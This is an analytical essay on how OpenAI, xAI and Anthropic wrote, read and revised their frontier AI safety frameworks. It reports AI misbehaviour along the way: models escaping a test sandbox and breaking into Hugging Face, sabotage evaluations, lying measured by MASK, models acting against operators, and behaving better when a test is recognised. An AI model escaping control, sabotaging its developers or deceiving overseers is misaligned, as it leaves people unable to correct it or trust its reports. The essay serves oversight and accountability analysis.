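| OpenAI's, with equal caution about both capabilities | The model may be High and may have long-range autonomy | Probably needed |

Suppose OpenAI's staff use ten models that are High in cybersecurity, four of which have long-range autonomy, and the proxy tests identify three of those four. On the critics' reading, OpenAI needs safeguards for all ten, including the six that could not do the harm in question. On OpenAI's reading, it needs them only for the three identified models, so one autonomous model runs without safeguards. OpenAI's reading saves a lot of work, but its safety depends on how often the proxy tests miss autonomous models.

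The evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed. Irregular's result suggests that the model could not sustain a complicated attack, but OpenAI thought its own network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The two definitions also overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate whole cyber operations, and a model that can do that is close to having long-range autonomy as the framework defines it.

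Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised a related concern. It asked GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage AI research tasks, and the model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied partly on inability. But the hazard may well have been small. The tasks were short, and Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage. Apollo otherwise found low rates of deception, which supports OpenAI's view that the model was unlikely to turn against the company.

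### Whether the wording was ambiguous

Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group's main arguments were that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place before release; that it could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first on tests of autonomous work; and that it should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

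Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's explanation, writing that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's side of the dispute, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through its full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. The proxy tests supported that finding, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it. Their judgement may be correct, but outsiders could not check it. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, chosen the tests and appointed the group that reviewed the results. Gallagher points out that no independent body could have settled the matter before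 the model's release.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The framework's table of thresholds has one column for risks and another for safeguards. The safeguards entry does not mention autonomy, but the risks entry introduces the danger of a model escaping OpenAI's controls with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI can fairly argue that it needs the safeguard only where that danger exists.

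Two other passages support the critics' reading. A second table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models with long-range autonomy that are High in any category, so the cyber entry would add little if it also depended on autonomy. An appendix lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has met the misalignment duty, including that the model cannot act autonomously. That argument would need support from evaluations of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust ones.

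This second passage is the stronger of the two because it affects the burden of proof. The appendix gives OpenAI a duty that it may satisfy by showing that the model lacks autonomy, while the clarification gives it no duty until someone shows that the model has autonomy. When nobody can measure autonomy well, a model that fails the appendix's rule therefore creates no duty under the clarification.

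An outside reading also mostly supports the critics. In April 2025, Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the High cyber duties as including misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably". He was writing before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so his hesitation is fair evidence that the wording was not perfectly clear. On balance, the critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's also has some basis in it.

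### What California's law can do about it

This dispute is about legal compliance because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which would otherwise be voluntary. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

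The law lets developers decide most of what goes into their safety plans. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer can also weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition to its plan before releasing the model, and the Midas Project would have had a much weaker legal case. Because OpenAI explained the condition in a system card instead, the legal question is whether the existing plan already contained it.

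Ambiguity in the framework would help OpenAI defend its statements about compliance more than its compliance itself. The law protects such statements when a company makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so OpenAI could defend its public explanation even if its reading of the framework turned out to be wrong. That protection does not extend to the duty to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant.

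The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation, so one could begin and end without the public learning of it. Gallagher doubts that the penalty deters much, since investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. One maximum fine would be less than a 700,000th of that. Nolan notes that fines could total several million dollars, depending on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. If OpenAI were found to have broken its own safety rules, the damage to its reputation might hurt it more than the fines.

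### A second framework for legal purposes

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the company's framework under the California law. Anthropic had already published its own compliance document. The new framework's top two cyber tiers repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, but with different consequences.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
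|---|---|---|
| Model at the High level in cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | "Appropriate" mitigations, with none listed for this tier |
| Model at the Critical level | Halt to development until OpenAI specifies safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Models used only by staff | Covers significant agents that staff use | Covers them "in some cases", for risks of evading oversight |
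| Changes to the text | Review at least once a year | Published reasons within 30 days of a material change |

The newer document also has tiers for loss of control, which depend partly on how autonomous and deceptive a model is, but OpenAI describes most of them as "exploratory". If the February dispute happened again, critics would find it harder to identify a specific legal duty that OpenAI had broken. They could argue that the older framework still counts, because OpenAI states that the two together describe its practices. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that it goes beyond what the law requires. That is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, but it also means that the most demanding promises are in the one OpenAI has not named as its legal framework.

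A few days later, OpenAI proposed federal legislation that would require annual independent audits. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the audits would test a developer against its own framework. An auditor might have ruled on the February dispute, but only by interpreting OpenAI's wording. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, so the auditor would have had the same difficulty with autonomy as OpenAI did.

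### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that a limited number of staff had used for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and began building better tests.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither was the model in the February dispute, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.3-Codex led to the attack.

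The incident was relevant to the condition OpenAI had described in February. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, the models had reportedly worked independently for days. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so the misalignment safeguards now seemed to be due even on its own reading. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now".

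He and Calvin also thought the unreleased model seemed to meet the Critical threshold, which should have halted its development. But Johnston acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" were open to interpretation. The threshold might require a model to find the most serious kind of flaw, one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system, and it was unclear whether these models had done so. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

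### The Critical designation and the later changes

In August OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reports that OpenAI also paused some frontier training after finding that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

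On 1 September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its highest threshold and one that none of its models had reached before. By the time *Path to Astra* described the safeguards that such a model needs, OpenAI already had one. The framework required roughly what OpenAI did, a pause followed by a description of safeguards, although the pause covered only some training. But OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and the announcement still linked to its April 2025 post about the existing version.

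The practical changes went further than the text. By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its staff's use of Codex. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the test was not independent and OpenAI had designed the system with that incident in mind. A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

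In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. This last rule avoids the problem OpenAI had in February, because staff can look up whether a model has access to tools but have to estimate its long-range autonomy. The rule also covers many models that could never carry out a long attack, and monitoring them accounts for part of the extra computing OpenAI uses.

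OpenAI announced these rules in a blog post, which it can change more easily than a framework with a formal review process. It is not clear that OpenAI had published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by then, or had decided whether the text would make misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy. The Model Spec, which OpenAI rewrote in October, describes how models should behave and does not set these capability thresholds.

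## xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty

OpenAI's dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had a good test for long-range autonomy. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a limit that anyone could check against a published score. In August 2025 it said it would deploy a model only if it lied on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. Six days later it reported that a new model had lied on 71.9 per cent of them.

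### How MASK counts a lie

A model that gives a false answer may be lying, or it may not know the right answer. Richard Ren and colleagues published MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) in 2025 to distinguish the two. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), testers first ask the model a question in a scenario that makes lying advantageous. They then ask in a separate scenario without that pressure to find out what the model believes, and compare the two answers.

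Suppose the model's instructions say that it speaks for a phone maker and must protect the brand, and a customer asks whether the batteries overheat. If the model says no here but says yes when asked neutrally, MASK counts a lie. xAI uses 1,000 questions and calculates the dishonesty rate as

P(lie) = (questions where the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer explicitly contradicts them) / (all questions)

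The denominator includes questions on which the model has no consistent belief, and it cannot lie on those. Two models might each contradict 60 per cent of their consistent beliefs on a test of 1,000 questions. A model with consistent beliefs on 900 questions would lie on 540 and score 54 per cent. A model with consistent beliefs on only 800 would lie on 480 and score 48 per cent, passing xAI's limit because it has fewer consistent beliefs. Evasive answers also lower the rate, because only an explicit contradiction counts as a lie.

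### The limit and the coding model

xAI had published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) in February, but it applied only to future models "not currently in development". By the dates xAI later gave, Grok 4 had been in training since about September 2024, so the draft did not cover it.

The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out on 20 August and set two numerical limits. For malicious use, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it had to keep "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI said it planned to add more thresholds.

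On the same day, xAI reported that Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent when its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) included an instruction to be honest. The company had therefore set a limit that its leading model already met. This was a shallow commitment in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, although it could still have stopped a later model with a higher rate.

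The first such model was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives its dishonesty rate as 71.9 per cent but does not mention the limit. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the rate, because it teaches the model to answer every request that shows no clear criminal intent. The company said the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", because it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Yet the card also says that xAI ran its usual safety tests because customers can use the model for general-purpose chat.

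*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the limit did not depend on a model's capabilities or use. That is right on the plain wording, and xAI had in effect added a condition that the model be a general assistant. The company's best defence is a clause near the end of the framework, under which the expected benefits of some types of release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The release of a coding model could qualify, but xAI did not invoke the clause or set out the benefits. xAI's example of such a release was a cyber model released to trusted defenders, a much narrower release than this one.

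Coding is also an odd exception to a limit meant to prevent loss of control. A coding agent runs commands and edits files, and its users often rely on its account of what it has done. xAI could have supported its argument by testing whether the model gave honest reports while coding, but it ran MASK through the ordinary API, without the software that lets the model work as a coding agent.

### Later scores

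| Model and date of card | Dishonesty rate | Conditions | Below 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | System prompt asks for honesty | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | No coding-agent software | No |
| Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, September 2025 | 47% | No honesty instruction | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, September 2025 | 63% | No honesty instruction | No |
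| Grok 4.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 49% | Production system prompt | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking, November 2025 | 46% | Production system prompt | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent, April 2026 | 27% | Modified version of MASK | Yes |

xAI's second result above the limit came from a general model, Grok 4 Fast. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports that when xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user, the rate fell from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning and from 63 to 54 per cent without reasoning. In its August framework, xAI had said that it instructs its models not to deceive. The card states in one place that xAI had adopted this measure for Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed system prompt contained no such instruction. xAI recommended that developers who needed truthful answers add one themselves.

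Secondary accounts of Grok 4.1 can mislead because some give its honesty rate and others its dishonesty rate. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) puts the Thinking version's dishonesty rate at 49 per cent and defines honesty as one minus that rate, or 51 per cent. LLM Stats' *MASK* leaderboard lists the model at 51.0 per cent beside a note that lower dishonesty rates are better, so a reader could easily conclude that the model had exceeded xAI's limit. The Decoder reported the figures correctly and noted that both versions did worse than Grok 4. The model card says that honesty training reduced Grok 4.1's lying, but does not give the rate before that training.

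The November card is more informative about the limit on restricted questions. xAI had not previously said whether it met this limit. The filter that screens users' requests missed 3 per cent of restricted biology questions and no restricted chemistry questions. When the questions came with prompt injections, text written to trick the system, it missed 20 per cent in biology and 12 per cent in chemistry. These figures do not show that xAI exceeded 1 in 20, because the model may refuse some requests that the filter misses. The framework also did not specify whether the limit applied to prompt injections.

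xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept both limits and the clause about benefits. It also stated that it complied with California's Senate Bill 53, under which a large developer must follow its published framework. A repeat of the 71.9 per cent result in 2026 could therefore have raised a legal question.

No such result appeared in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The 27 per cent is well below the limit, but xAI did not explain how it had modified MASK. It gave Grok 4 the same 43 per cent as on the original test, so either the change made no difference to Grok 4 or the two figures come from different tests. xAI gave no score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK's system prompts interfered with the copies' instructions. That technical reason is plausible, but xAI still released the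 mode without a public result to compare with its own limit.

### What the rate says about loss of control

Testing honesty makes some sense because people who supervise an AI system depend partly on what it tells them, and a model that readily contradicts its own beliefs would be harder to supervise. A score of 71.9 per cent is a reason to examine a model more closely.

A score below 50 per cent is much weaker evidence of safety. In MASK the pressure to lie comes from the scenario, so a model may lie because its instructions seem to call for it. Loss of control instead concerns a model that deceives its developers against their instructions. The Grok 4 Fast result fits this explanation. A few words in the system prompt cut its dishonesty rate by more than half, and they could hardly have removed a tendency to deceive acquired in training.

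A model's score can improve while another danger grows, as happened with Grok 4.20. xAI thought better instruction-following might explain why the model was more honest, but found that it also made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. With such prompts, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32 per cent of audit scenarios, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as xAI acknowledged in its August framework. A model that could do this might score very well, even though it would be the most worrying kind for someone concerned about deliberate deception.

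*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That is slightly too strong for very high scores, but it is a fair judgement of the limit. xAI's documents don't explain why a dishonesty rate of 49 per cent would be acceptable and 51 per cent would not.

The sabotage audits in the Grok 4.20 card measure the hazard more directly. They test whether the model acts against its operator without being told to, in scenarios where the operator is doing something highly unethical. The model acted against xAI in 4 per cent of the relevant scenarios (down from 12 per cent for Grok 4) and against users in 14 per cent (down from 23 per cent), but xAI set no limit on either rate.

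### Whether 49 per cent shows tuning

Grok 4.1 Thinking scored close enough to the limit to raise the suspicion that xAI adjusted the model or the test until the model passed. The company knew the limit, chose the system prompt and ran the test itself. It also trained the model for honesty and could have stopped training as soon as the score fell below 50 per cent.

Chance could easily explain the score. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of possible questions, the standard error of a 49 per cent rate is

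√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore about 46 to 52 per cent. A model whose true rate was exactly 50 per cent would score 49 per cent or less on more than a quarter of such samples, so the result is only weak evidence that Grok 4.1 met the limit.

The other scores add little evidence. Three of the seven in the table are within five points of the limit, and all three are below it. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, this would happen one time in eight. Two of the three also come from versions of the same model, so they may not be independent. Testing for bunching below a limit requires far more scores than this.

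xAI's conduct with its other models counts against tuning. It published scores of 63 and 71.9 per cent, so it evidently did not think it had to get below 50 per cent to release a model. It also knew of an instruction that would have cut Grok 4 Fast's rate to 21 per cent with reasoning, and left it out of the deployed prompt. A company trying to pass the test would probably have used it. The explanation that best fits all the scores is that the limit had little influence on xAI's decisions.

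xAI could settle the matter by publishing the MASK score of each version it tested during training, the date and system prompt of each run, and its reason for choosing the version it released. Many runs just above 50 per cent, followed by a release after the first one below it, would suggest tuning. Even then, the training might have made the model more honest in general, which is what a limit should encourage. An outside laboratory could check by giving the released model new questions of the same kind. A rate near 49 per cent would suggest a real improvement, while one of 60 per cent would suggest that xAI had fitted the model to the test. The laboratory should also report how often the model had consistent beliefs, in case the rate had fallen only because the model had become more confused.

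### The limit disappears

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, does not mention MASK and contains neither numerical limit. It says xAI will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. To decide this, the company reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, which the document does not list, and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

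Parts of the new text are stricter. xAI dropped the clause that let expected benefits outweigh a benchmark result, and promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It also took much of the structure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which may be why it rewrote the document. Because MASK was a poor measure of loss of control, xAI may have removed the limit in good faith to correct a mistake. Grok 4.20 had easily met the limit in April, so xAI did not need to remove it to keep selling that model.

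But an honest correction should come with a reason, and the framework gives none for dropping the limit. xAI also did not replace it with a better measure, such as a maximum rate in its sabotage audits. A critic who could compare 71.9 with the limit of 50 in August 2025 would have to argue under the 2026 text that xAI had misjudged what was acceptable, without knowing where its tiers begin.

The company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, still tests for dishonesty. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both report results on a version of MASK called "MASK-Rectified". SpaceXAI corrected the Grok 4.6 result five days after publishing the card. Under the old framework, a correction like that could have moved a model across the limit.

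## Anthropic's capability thresholds and their revisions

xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty without giving a reason. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has revised its safety framework eight times since 2023 and has explained nearly every change, so outsiders can compare the old wording with the new and judge whether the reasons hold up.

### The original policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2 and called ASL-3 the next level of risk. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to train models grew faster than its ability to protect them (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible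 Scaling Policy v3*).

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened this narrow exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It also separated capability thresholds from ASLs, which it redefined as sets of safeguards.

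In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version, and it relaxed two of the rules it had not met. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. It had also not designed one set of tests to establish the required sixfold buffer between a model and a threshold, and it dropped the buffer, explaining that the science could not yet support a precise one.

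The loss of the buffer was more serious than the three-day delay, which hardly matters. Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This put the burden of proof on the company, which also decided whether it had met it.

The table compares the wording before and after the main later changes, up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

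| Subject and date of change | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| The next safety level, March 2025 | Anthropic would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | Anthropic will reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards |
| Theft by insiders, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider |
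| Missing safeguards, February 2026 | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| AI research, February 2026 | A model that could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
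| Novel chemical or biological weapons, May 2026 | A model that could "significantly help threat actors" cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | A model that could "functionally substitute for" scarce experts on weapons as damaging as COVID-19 or worse |
| AI research, July 2026 | As in February, with a clarification in April | Progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI, or a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers |

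### The promise to define ASL-4

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that, besides the definition, Anthropic promised in 2023 to specify "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. With these tests, staff and outsiders would have known in advance which results meant a model was close to needing stronger safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining each level before reaching the previous one would add needless complexity. That is a good reason to stop numbering the levels, but it does not explain why Anthropic gave up the warning tests, which it could have attached to each threshold separately.

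When Obsolete asked about the promise in May 2025, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that Anthropic had a rigorous process for changing it. Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's changelog, which states plainly that the company had decided not to keep the commitment. The summary on Anthropic's website mentions only the commitment's replacement, so someone reading the summary could easily have missed the change.

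### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It gave a reason for each danger the standard addressed. A catastrophe involving chemical or biological weapons at this level would require many people to have an unguarded model, and they would be more likely to get one by finding a general way around the safeguards than by theft. For automated AI research, the worry was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft. Few employees could steal the weights in any case.

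The argument is weaker than it looks because an outsider can take over an employee's account. A standard that does not have to stop a sophisticated insider may not stop a criminal group using that insider's access. Anthropic also did not say how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders. If the term covers everyone who can run software on the weights, it could include much of the technical staff.

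The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments and joined Anthropic in January 2025, later said that people had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required preventing even technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. His account supports the view that Anthropic was correcting an unclear rule, but it also suggests that the company would not have been ready to release Opus 4 under the stricter reading.

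Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger, although it had not established that the model needed them. It was therefore not trying to avoid ASL-3 altogether, even though it narrowed one part of this demanding standard. Outsiders can't tell how much protection was lost without knowing how many employees the change covered.

### The end of the pause commitment

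Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. It turned many of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not "commit to following" them unilaterally.

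Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

Let C mean that a model crosses any of the capability thresholds, and S that Anthropic has the required safeguards. Leaving aside the exception for rivals, the old policy required a pause if

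C and not S

Let R mean that Anthropic has a model that crosses the AI research threshold, or will soon have one, and L that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The main rule in version 3 requires a delay if

R and L and not S

Under a second rule, if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards and delay its own models if necessary. A model that can help people make biological weapons therefore creates no duty to pause unless it also crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It also promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

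The new policy added a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover Anthropic's public models and the riskiest models used only by its staff, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The company must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent.

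Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic was right to admit the change, but says the company broke promises people had relied on. In 2023 an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had told a critic that the policy's conditions for pausing were "very clear". Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded in 2026 that many staff had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism. Hubinger replied that he had described where the lines were but had not claimed they would never move.

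Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and after 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without such safeguards. Version 3 goes further by allowing Anthropic to cross a threshold first. This is the revision route, because Anthropic removed the duty while the hazard remained. Anthropic was not correcting a mistaken threshold, since it never claimed that the models were less dangerous than it had thought. But it announced the change and gave its reasons before any model triggered the old duty, so anyone who read the announcement would have known that the duty no longer applied.

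Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without a definite line that could halt development, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky led the rewrite and published a long defence of it the day it came out. In the passage that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

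Karnofsky's argument starts with the next thresholds in the old policy, which people generally understood to require security against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it almost as severely. He didn't think Anthropic should pause alone.

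Evidence about a model's abilities was also likely to be unclear. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that the risk from novices making weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The same staff would therefore have had to judge ambiguous evidence when one conclusion could stop the company's main business.

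Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His statement that the pressure existed is credible because it reflects badly on his employer and on the policy he helped design. His assurance that the decisions were reasonable is weaker evidence, because people under pressure are poor judges of how it affects them, and no outsider has checked the decisions.

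He also thinks the old policy made Anthropic's safeguards against misuse for biological and chemical weapons much harder to get around. Researchers prioritised the filters partly because the policy required them, and many departments had to cooperate to deploy them. Demanding requirements seem to have helped when the company could meet them in time, but to have distorted its judgement, or threatened to, when it could not.

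Instead of removing the duty to pause, Anthropic could have kept it and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3 states that third parties would probably be the best judges for the whole industry, but that no well-established organisations yet do the public reviews Anthropic has in mind. Even with such a body, Karnofsky would have objected to pausing while competitors continued.

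### Deciding "not reached" when the tests run out

A capability test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails the test. Suppose a company gives its model 50 tasks from a junior researcher's job. If the model completes 10, it clearly cannot replace the researcher. If it completes 49, it still may or may not be able to, because the job also includes choosing problems, noticing mistakes and working for months without much guidance. The company then needs a harder test or has to rely on judgement.

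On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had identified and reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research.

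This looks like raising the threshold just as models reached it, but Anthropic continued much of its analysis of the hazard. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage a company's work. However, Anthropic no longer had to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

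### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's system cards label the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known kinds of weapon and people with basic technical training, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons and much more capable teams.

Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. The new wording covers a broader range of weapons, because a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, but it requires more help from the model, which must now be able to take the place of a world-leading specialist. An imaginary well-funded team might have a 1 per cent chance of making such a weapon alone, 6 per cent with the model and 30 per cent with a leading specialist. A sixfold increase is surely significant help, but the model is nowhere near replacing the specialist.

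Two weeks later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 stated that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that it did not cross CB-2. The old threshold described similar help, with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, which also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. But Anthropic would have had to base that conclusion on the scale of the damage, whereas the new wording allowed it to rely on the difference between helping experts and replacing them.

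Anthropic's only published reason for the change is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". A sensible argument for this is that almost any capable model gives an expert team some help, so "significantly" could mean nearly anything, whereas a shortage of specialists is a real obstacle to making new weapons. That argument would apply to any developer's models, but Anthropic published no data with the change, and nobody can safely test the threshold directly by asking a team to build a new weapon.

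Crossing CB-2 would have had modest practical consequences. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to share warnings and recommendations with policymakers. It recommends that the industry go much further, with security against well-resourced thieves, and it would have had to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met that standard itself. Since version 3 requires no pause at CB-2, Anthropic had less to lose by declaring the threshold crossed than it would have had in 2025. Of all the revisions, this one looks most like relabelling, but the evidence does not settle whether it was.

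### The research-speed test

Anthropic has had even more trouble defining its threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could do two years' worth of AI progress in one. Readers could take this to mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of each researcher, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. The two differ because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the results.

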